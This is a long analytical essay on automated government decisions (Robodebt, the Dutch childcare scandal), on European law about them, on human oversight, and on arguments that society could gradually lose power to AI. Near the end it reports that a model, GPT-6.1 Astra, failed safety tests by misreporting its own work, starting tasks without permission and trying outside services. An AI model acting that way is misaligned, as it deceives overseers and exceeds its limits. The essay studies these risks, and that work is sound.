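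The commission also referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them and cleared the other four. One had intentionally misled officials in another department while the proposal was on its way to ministers. The other had misled the Ombudsman, who was investigating whether the scheme was lawful. The agency did not refer either of them to prosecutors, partly because their admissions to its investigators cannot be used in a criminal trial.

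Robodebt was far cruder than the governing machine Dubarle imagined, since it predicted nothing and could not even describe the past correctly. But it fits Wiener's fear rather well, because a few officials and ministers used a simple program to make demands of hundreds of thousands of people, who had little means of answering back.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands the software was more sophisticated, and its part in the harm is harder to isolate. About 583,000 Dutch households receive a childcare benefit, according to the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax administration used a statistical model to give applications a risk score, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the riskiest applications by hand before paying, and could change the amount.

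An indicator of this kind can seem accurate because officials check the people it flags more often. Suppose that 10% of both Dutch and non-Dutch applicants make a mistake, but officials check 20% of the non-Dutch applicants and 5% of the Dutch ones. They will find mistakes by 2% of the non-Dutch applicants and 0.5% of the Dutch ones. Anyone who counts only the mistakes found will think that non-Dutch applicants are four times as likely to make one.

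The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in 2020 that using nationality in the model was unlawful and discriminatory, and the tax administration stopped using the model that July. In its penalty decision, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully processing personal data.

However, much of the scandal had little to do with the model. A team looking for organised fraud treated the clients of whole childcare agencies as suspects. According to NL Times, an agency in Eindhoven noticed in late 2016 that an official had listed parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. At a daycare centre in Almere, half the parents had lost their benefit, and nearly all of those who lost it were of foreign origin. When the data protection authority asked about this in 2017, the tax administration denied using second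 nationality to select people.

Officials also interpreted the law so strictly that small errors could be ruinous. Suppose a year's childcare costs €10,000, the benefit pays €9,000, and the mother cannot prove that she paid €200 of her own €1,000 share. Under a proportionate rule, she would be entitled to 90% of the €9,800 she can prove, or €8,820, and would repay €180. The tax administration demanded the whole €9,000 back, and the highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. If the model led an official to read a family's papers, this all-or-nothing rule determined how much the family had to repay.

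Officials reviewed the applications that the model picked out, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they were not told why an application had scored highly. An official who knows only that a model flagged a family as suspicious has a reason to look for problems, and childcare paperwork often contains some.

The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the 2024 report of a parliamentary inquiry committee, the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. That seems fair, since judges had upheld the harshest rule without using an algorithm.

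### Control without walls

The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze described a new kind of power in "Postscript on the Societies of Control" (1990). Michel Foucault had written about societies that discipline people in closed places such as schools, barracks, factories and prisons. Deleuze thought these were giving way to societies in which control continues everywhere and constantly adjusts. For instance, an employee's training never ends, and her pay varies with her results.

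Deleuze took his clearest example from the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari, who imagined a city where residents open the gates of their streets with an electronic card that may stop working on some days or at some hours. The gates matter less than the computer that tracks where everyone is and determines whether they may be there. Deleuze said that individuals had become "dividuals", people whom institutions handle as separable pieces of data, and that "man is no longer man enclosed, but man in debt". Both descriptions fit the student with the false debt, who appeared as a yearly total in one file and a row of zeros in another, which a program joined.

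But the enclosed places did not go away. The number of Americans in prisons and jails roughly doubled between 1990 and 2008. Robodebt relied on old methods of control, such as threatening letters and debt collectors. Deleuze's essay suggestively describes one tendency but offers little evidence that it was replacing the others.

Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher, developed a more detailed theory, partly with Thomas Berns. She calls it algorithmic governmentality, after Foucault's word for ways of directing people's conduct. Computers first collect the data people leave behind, whatever its original purpose. Software then searches the data for correlations, and companies or governments use the resulting profiles to anticipate what people may do and change their surroundings in advance. For example, an insurer can quietly raise the price for customers whose phones often move along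 roads at three in the morning, without forbidding anyone to drive at night.

Rouvroy is mainly concerned that nobody in this process asks the driver why she drives at night. She might be a nurse going home. If a law banned driving at night, she could at least break it, defend herself in court and campaign with others for its repeal. But when her price is based on a profile, she may never learn that she belongs to a category, or who else is in it.

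Rouvroy's account describes insurance and advertising better than it describes the two scandals. Robodebt addressed people by name and demanded explanations from them, and it was unjust partly because it made those explanations so hard to give. In the Dutch case, officials chose to use nationality, so it was not a hidden pattern that software had discovered. Victims in both countries also found one another, went to court and obtained compensation, which should be very difficult if such power bypasses its subjects as completely as Rouvroy claims.

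Müller (2022) recounts in *The History of Digital Ethics* that in 1968 the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asked how people could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers". Deleuze and Rouvroy also tend to describe power as anonymous. But investigators in Australia were able to name the people who had misled others, and they would have had little reason to look for them if they had accepted a theory in which data governs by itself.

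### What European law allows

In 1978 France passed an early law on the subject, forbidding courts to base a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, goes much further. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them.

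An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she has explicitly consented, or if a law authorises it and protects her interests. In cases of contract or consent, she can ask for a human to step in, give her point of view and contest the decision. A European government that wanted a scheme like Robodebt would therefore probably need a statute with safeguards, whereas Australian officials had avoided going to parliament.

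European data protection authorities have said that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if a company merely pays somebody to click "approve". They say the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

A German case tested another way around the rule. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The bank could not explain the score, so if this argument had succeeded, nobody would have owed her an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling closed the gap but did not settle how strongly a lender must draw on a score for this to apply.

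The Court ruled on a related case in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the firm had used her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not meet that requirement, but the firm might meet it by telling her how much different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed with another €200 of monthly income. If the firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs her right to an explanation against the firm's interest in secrecy.

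One sentence of this kind of explanation would have shown the Australian student what was wrong: the department had assumed she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year. The notices did not explain how the department had calculated people's debts.

The Dutch risk model is a harder case for Article 22 because it selected whom officials would examine, and the officials then made the decision. The Dutch government was uncertain enough about whether the article applied to seek advice, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gave in *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). By the Court's reasoning on SCHUFA, a score should count as a decision if officials nearly always follow it. But a family could also suffer if an official ignores the score and takes six months to approve the claim.

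Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used for credit, public benefits and employment, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which experiments have found even in professionals. Lawmakers have postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit, benefits and employment. Article 14 gives the applicant no powers, but Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of some decisions in which a high-risk system played a part.

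In September 2026, California adopted a narrower rule that banned firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on AI in the workplace in October 2025. The effect of such a ban depends on what counts as a human decision. A manager who receives a list of 40 names can approve them all in ten minutes, and for the workers this would differ little from a decision made by AI alone.

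### Ben Green on human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring human oversight of these algorithms may do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human involvement. He found that all assume people can oversee algorithms well, although the evidence suggests that people mostly cannot.

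Reviewers let mistakes through, but they also overrule the computer when it is right. Suppose that a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong ones but also overturns 5% of the 9,000 right ones. She has removed 300 errors and added 450, so there are now 1,150. If e is the system's error rate, c the share of errors she corrects and w the share of correct decisions she spoils, her review helps only when

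c × e > w × (1 − e)

If the system is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 30% of its errors, she does more good than harm only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 3.3% of its correct decisions. If the system is wrong 30% of the time and she catches the same share of errors, that limit rises to almost 13%. Human review therefore tends to help most where the system is so poor that an agency probably shouldn't be using it.

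People may also overrule software unfairly. The economist Alex Albright studied judges in Kentucky who received risk scores for people awaiting trial. The judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Green's other criticism is political. The rule helps to legitimise doubtful systems, because an agency that might otherwise struggle to defend one can point to the official who checks every case. When something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, reports that Green has also noted that reviewers often have many cases and little time.

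The arithmetic does not justify dropping human review everywhere. A reviewer with enough time and information that the program lacks could easily have a high c and a low w. The old Australian compliance officers were like this because they could telephone an employer and ask what someone had earned in March. But employing them cost money, and Robodebt's expected savings depended on doing without them.

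### Contesting, inspecting and not automating

The person affected by a decision often knows more about her case than any reviewer and has a stronger reason to find the mistake. A right to contest the decision is therefore valuable, but much less so if doing nothing counts against her. In the Australian trials, most people did not respond. If an agency must have evidence of what she earned before it can collect a debt, she loses nothing by missing a letter. Without that requirement, the people least able to deal with paperwork will pay most often.

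Robodebt also showed that a successful appeal could help only the person who made it. Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly ruled that income averaging could not prove a debt. The department recalculated the debts of the people who had appealed but kept averaging everyone else's income. First-level rulings were unpublished, so other people could not learn of them. When a woman named Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on the method. The royal commission recommended publishing important first-level decisions and bringing them to the attention of senior officials, which would let one person's successful appeal help others.

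Green would intervene earlier, before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Robodebt would have had trouble passing such a review, because people who had done casual work could have explained what was wrong with it.

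The royal commission made related proposals, including publishing business rules and algorithms and creating a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian government accepted both a legal framework for automation and an audit body, according to UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response*. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member whose criticism of averaging had influenced a tribunal ruling, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of the harm.

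Australia had institutions that should have stopped Robodebt. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes the commissioner's dismay that four of them, including the Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal, had not hindered it. The Ombudsman asked the right question in 2017, received a misleading answer and reported that the system raised accurate debts. Ministers then cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was sound. An inspector can legitimise a bad system as easily as a human reviewer can, particularly if he depends on the agency for information. The commission therefore proposed that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman.

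Sometimes an agency should not automate a decision, especially when a mistake is hard to undo and the computer does not have the facts. For example, Australia's tax data did not show what most people had earned in a given fortnight, so no reviewer, explanation or audit could have made the data sufficient evidence.

Refusing all automation would hurt people too, since families wait longer for money when officials calculate every payment by hand. An agency could let software approve claims and pay people what they are owed, but allow only an official with evidence to refuse a claim or demand money back. Some ineligible people would then receive money, and the government would have to accept that cost openly. But this arrangement would not have saved the Dutch mother from repaying €9,000 over a missing €200, because an official with all the evidence would have applied the same rule.

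## Can a society become dependent on machines without choosing to?

Robodebt began with a proposal that ministers approved, so a royal commission could later find out who had misled whom. A country could come to depend on machines without any such proposal. A bank might replace its loan officers with software, a newspaper its subeditors and a ministry its clerks, each for good reasons of its own. Thirty years later the country might be unable to manage without the software, although no minister or voter chose that result.

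In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence over their institutions step by step as AI replaces human participation. They argue that this could end in catastrophe even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

### The argument in six steps

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and governments serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
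2. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation.
3. AI that does the work weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where an institution already gains by harming people, AI can pursue that gain more effectively.
5. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so a problem in one makes the others harder to correct.
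6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and eventually even to keep themselves alive.

A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages loses revenue when a fever spreads through the factories, so it has a reason to build hospitals even if nobody in the treasury cares about the sick. To break up a demonstration, it needs police officers who are willing to do it, and some of them will have cousins in the crowd. Once machines do the factory work and the policing, the government no longer has that financial reason to protect workers' health, and it no longer needs officers who are willing to act against the crowd.

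The fifth step explains why people might not simply vote for something better. A company that needs few workers can spend some of its profits on lobbying. AI systems write much of the news, and voters who read it may come to see the company's position as common sense. The state now gets its revenue from the company instead of from wages, so it has little reason to object. In *Position*, the conference version of the paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible".

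Samuel Butler also expected people to make themselves dependent by pursuing their own interests, but his machines still needed people to look after them, which gave people some protection. That protection disappears in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, where institutions need people less and less even though people depend on them as much as ever. Wiener had already made this point about workers when he compared automatic machines with slave labour. Kulveit and colleagues extend the reasoning to taxpayers, soldiers, voters and audiences, and argue that these groups' losses reinforce one another.

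### Savings, votes and oil money

A pensioner does no paid work, yet politicians court her. She has savings, a legal right to her pension and a vote, whether or not anyone needs her labour. If everyone owned shares in the companies that ran the machines, a whole population might live as she does.

This is a good objection, because work and power are less closely linked than the second step suggests. But the pensioner lives among people who work. Judges and tax officials enforce her claims, and many of them have elderly parents or expect to grow old themselves. Her comfort is therefore weak evidence about a country where hardly anyone works.

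Kulveit and colleagues draw a different comparison, with rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or other natural resources and so have less need to tax their citizens or bargain with them. Several such governments are rich and give their people very little say. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, is an exception. Political scientists disagree about how general the pattern is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods, reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not on the whole make governments more authoritarian.

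The Norwegian case suggests that it matters what a country has in place before the money arrives. If so, the comparison supports writing people's claims on AI profits into law early more than it supports the idea that such claims must fail.

Kulveit and colleagues point to a reply by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that owning capital will not prevent human disempowerment. Owners could be disempowered, for example, if their wealth grew more slowly than the economy. Suppose an economy run largely by AI grows by 20% a year, while a household spends most of what its shares earn, so its wealth grows by only 5%. After 20 years the household is about 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen by 93%.

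This household has lost relative power without becoming poor. It loses in absolute terms only if the things it needs, such as land and electricity, rise in price faster than its wealth grows. It could avoid most of the relative loss by spending less, or by owning shares through a public fund that reinvests most of its income. The objection about ownership therefore holds for people who own something, provided that courts still protect them, but most of the world's people own very little.

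### A loyal assistant for everyone

AI might also give ordinary people more influence. The Australian student with the false debt could have shown the letter to an AI assistant, which would probably have spotted the averaging in a few seconds and drafted her appeal. Until now, only organisations with lawyers and analysts could get help this good whenever they wanted it.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, expects disempowerment even if engineers make AI do what its users and developers want. He thinks people would voluntarily give such systems more and more power, in a vicious circle.

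Loyal assistants could leave their users worse off. Suppose a town taxes wages at 20% and has 100 employers, each paying 60 in wages. A machine would do the same work for 50. An employer who buys one saves 10 and costs the town 12 in tax. If the town's spending benefits all the employers equally, he loses only 0.12 in public services, so a perfectly loyal assistant will advise him to buy the machine. When all 100 have done so, each has saved 10 but lost 12 in public services, and the workers have lost their wages.

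An assistant's loyalty to each user doesn't solve this problem, because no user can solve it alone. The town could solve it by taxing machines or profits, and the same assistants could help its people draft the law and work out who would pay. So the objection is right that AI could strengthen people, but they would have to use it to make decisions together, and the employers would have reasons to delay.

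### How strong is the feedback?

Kulveit and colleagues give plausible examples of how the economy, culture and the state influence one another, but they do not measure how strongly. A small model shows why the strength matters. Suppose AI makes the economy 10 points less responsive to what people want. Each point lost there makes the state a points less responsive, and each point the state loses costs the economy another b points. As long as ab is less than 1, the economy's total loss is

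10/(1 − ab)

If a and b are both 0.5, the total is 13.3 points, which is not much worse than the original loss. If both are 0.9, it is about 53 points. If ab is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until something outside the model stops it. The claim that people could not recover seems to hold only if ab is near or above 1, and nobody knows whether the real value is close to that. There is also no agreed definition of a "point", and Kulveit and colleagues accept that researchers still have to develop suitable measures.

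The numbers could also be negative. If voters who lose their jobs elect a government that protects them, the state becomes more responsive as the economy becomes less so, which is negative feedback, as in a thermostat. With a at −0.5 and b at 0.5, the economy's total loss is 8 points, less than the original 10.

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for containing only feedback that makes matters worse and for treating people as onlookers. He expects conflict, and cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who took union action in 2023 to demand rules on AI. He also expects countries to differ, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different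 laws and institutions.

Jedlička's best example of resistance is the screenwriters, who won limits on how studios could use AI. The machine-breakers are a less encouraging example, since he concedes that the direct effects of their revolts were often short-lived. He says the gradual disempowerment argument assumes that security forces equipped with AI would prevent a revolution. If that assumption is right, resistance is most likely to work early, while strikes still hurt employers and governments still need human soldiers. But people often don't resist until they have lost something, and by then resistance may be less likely to work.

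Differences between countries could also either reduce dependence on AI or increase it. A cautious country gives others a working example of how to live with less AI, but it may lose business to its neighbours and relax its rules to win that business back.

Jedlička himself describes a process that fits the original argument rather well. Societies often get stuck with a technology that is not the best available because of money already spent, habits and the need to match what everyone else is using. In the 1840s British railways used tracks of different widths, and Parliament settled on one of them in the Gauge Act of 1846. The Great Western Railway had chosen the wider track, and people did reverse that choice, but the last of the track was not converted until 1892, 46 years after the Act, and trains kept running in the meantime.

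### A test for control

Arguments about whether humanity is losing control are hard to settle without defining what would count as losing it. Chin and colleagues make the question easier to test by defining control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. Their definition excludes goals that would come about without any action, such as the sun rising.

Chin and colleagues require a working feedback loop and enough possible responses. They also require that people can change their goals as well as set them, and that the parts of an organisation pursue compatible goals. "Reliably" can be defined by a number, such as equipment that works 95% of the time, but whoever sets the goal chooses that number.

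Suppose a city wants ambulances to reach 95% of heart attack patients within eight minutes, and its dispatch software achieves this. The city is in control of that goal. The ambulance service could test whether the city also depends on the software by using telephones and paper maps for one quiet night. If it reaches only 60% of patients in time, the city depends on the software for this goal. To test whether it can still reset its goal, the city could ask the supplier to put strokes ahead of broken legs. If nobody can make that change, the city has lost that ability, even though ambulances still arrive on time.

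Under a test like this, a mayor could put the city back in control just by announcing that 60% had been the goal all along. Someone other than the mayor should therefore choose the goal before the test starts. The definition is harder to apply to humanity as a whole, which seldom sets shared goals and may never have had much control to lose.

Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If litigants swamp the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, judges may no longer be able to establish the truth, even though no machine runs the courts. So the last step of the gradual disempowerment argument doesn't require machines to end up in charge.

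An accident can reveal a dependence that nobody chose. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. No government had decided that air travel should depend on one company's security software. Thousands of organisations had bought it separately, and many of them discovered the combined effect on the same morning. The software was ordinary code with no AI in control of anything, so a society can become dependent in this way without highly capable machines. But the affected organisations recovered within days, because engineers knew what had happened and could undo it.

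### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence about AI and individual judgement. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used software to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, without reading users' messages themselves.

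They looked for three ways a conversation with Claude might lead a user astray. Claude might distort her beliefs, for example by agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. It might replace her moral judgement by declaring her partner "toxic" when she asks for a verdict. Or she might let it act for her by sending a man she is dating a message it wrote, without changing a word. The software rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe.

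| What the software found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a user in an acute crisis | about 0.3% |

Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer than severe risks of distorted beliefs, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of all use.

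The method has several weaknesses. Claude did the rating, so one version of the product was used to rate others. Its ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so Claude could rate a moderate case as severe and still be within that margin. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so if a user sent a message Claude had written and later regretted it, they would know only if she said so in the same conversation. They therefore think they probably missed some of the harm.

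Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe risks became more common over the year, but the researchers could not tell why. The kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

Users also gave the risky conversations more approval than average. A company that trained its models only to win approval might therefore make the problem worse without intending to, which is the mechanism proposed in the fourth step of the argument. But when the researchers tested one of the models Anthropic uses to score answers during training, they found that it did little to encourage or discourage risky answers.

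Sharma and colleagues say less about dependence in the study. They don't count a lost skill as disempowering unless a person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. In their view, a sailor who has satellite navigation loses nothing that matters if she can no longer steer by the stars. By this standard, forgetting the streets doesn't disempower the van driver as long as her device works. They recorded heavy reliance separately, as something that might make the other problems worse. About a quarter of users who relied on Claude to a moderate or severe degree seemed to have lost or rejected all other support.

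Conversations also cannot show whether an institution has become dependent. A man asking Claude what to text his girlfriend is not evidence of whether the tax office could operate without it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone and then spread any distorted judgements they have, which would link individual use to institutions, but their data do not test this.

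### Who writes the code

AI companies may be the first organisations to depend heavily on AI. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the company benefits from making Claude look useful.

Even if the figure is exact, Anthropic might lose less than 80% of its output without Claude. Suppose a team merges 100 pages of code a week, and people write 20 of them. They spend half their time writing and the other half directing Claude and checking its work. If Claude stopped, they could write full-time and produce 40 pages. Output would fall by 60%, a serious loss, but the team could still work.

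That calculation assumes that the engineers still understand the code Claude wrote and can still write their own. Their ability to write code may fade over the years, as flying skills do in pilots who rarely fly by hand. A company could check by having some teams work without AI for a week and measuring what they finish. This would measure dependence much better than the share of code that Claude writes.

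A company might also be able to stop using a machine but unwilling to. At 40 pages a week it would fall behind a competitor producing 100, so its managers could reasonably say that they had no choice. Butler would have taken that answer as proof of servitude, but the pressure comes from other people, and an agreement among the companies could relieve it.

### Two pauses and a cancelled release

In 2026 one of the leading companies did stop some of its work, more than once. Miranda's (2026) *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* reported on 19 August that OpenAI had suspended training of its most advanced models for two weeks after finding security risks in Astra, its next model. *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, in the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, describes a narrower pause. It covered only reinforcement learning, in which a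 model learns from rewards for success, and only for models that OpenAI meant to release. The pause followed the July attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI used the time to strengthen its security and monitoring. The company released GPT-6 Astra in early September, at first to a few organisations, and said it was prepared to slow down again.

By the end of September OpenAI had paused training of its most promising models, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), which draws on reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which wrote better than its predecessors and needed less help with long tasks. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that honesty was among the tests the model failed. It misreported what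 it had and had not done more often than the previous version, and it sometimes started tasks without permission or tried to use outside services when that might be unsafe.

These decisions count against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI held back a more capable model that was almost ready to sell after its own tests went badly. The test results also reached people who could act on them before customers had the model, as feedback should.

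But the company gave up less than the word "cancelled" suggests. The August pause lasted two weeks, and InfoCity reports that OpenAI intends to train the base of GPT-6.1 Astra further and build new models from it. OpenAI also made these decisions unilaterally and could reverse them unilaterally, and they did not oblige competitors to wait.

### Stopping what people already use

OpenAI paused the training of models that its customers did not yet have, so people could go on using the models it had already released.

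A system is harder to withdraw once people are using it. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested, some because they had become attached to it, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Those users had a newer model and could also switch to another company's. A hospital that had built its appointments, records and prescriptions around a single model would have had much stronger reasons to object.

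Societies sometimes give up systems they rely on. Germany decided in 2011 to close its nuclear power stations, which had supplied over a fifth of its electricity, and shut the last three in April 2023. It had twelve years and other ways to generate power, and it did not try to live without electricity, which no modern country could do for long. Similarly, a government might well be able to drop one AI company, or one use of AI, long after it had lost the ability to manage without any AI.

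OpenAI's pauses are therefore evidence that people can still stop building a more powerful system, at least for a while and when the company's managers are worried. Whether people could stop using such a system depends on what alternatives they have when they try. A benefits office that has kept enough trained clerks can go back to paying people by hand, slowly and with mistakes. If it has dismissed them to save money, a minister with full legal power to switch off the software would have to choose between a faulty system and no payments.
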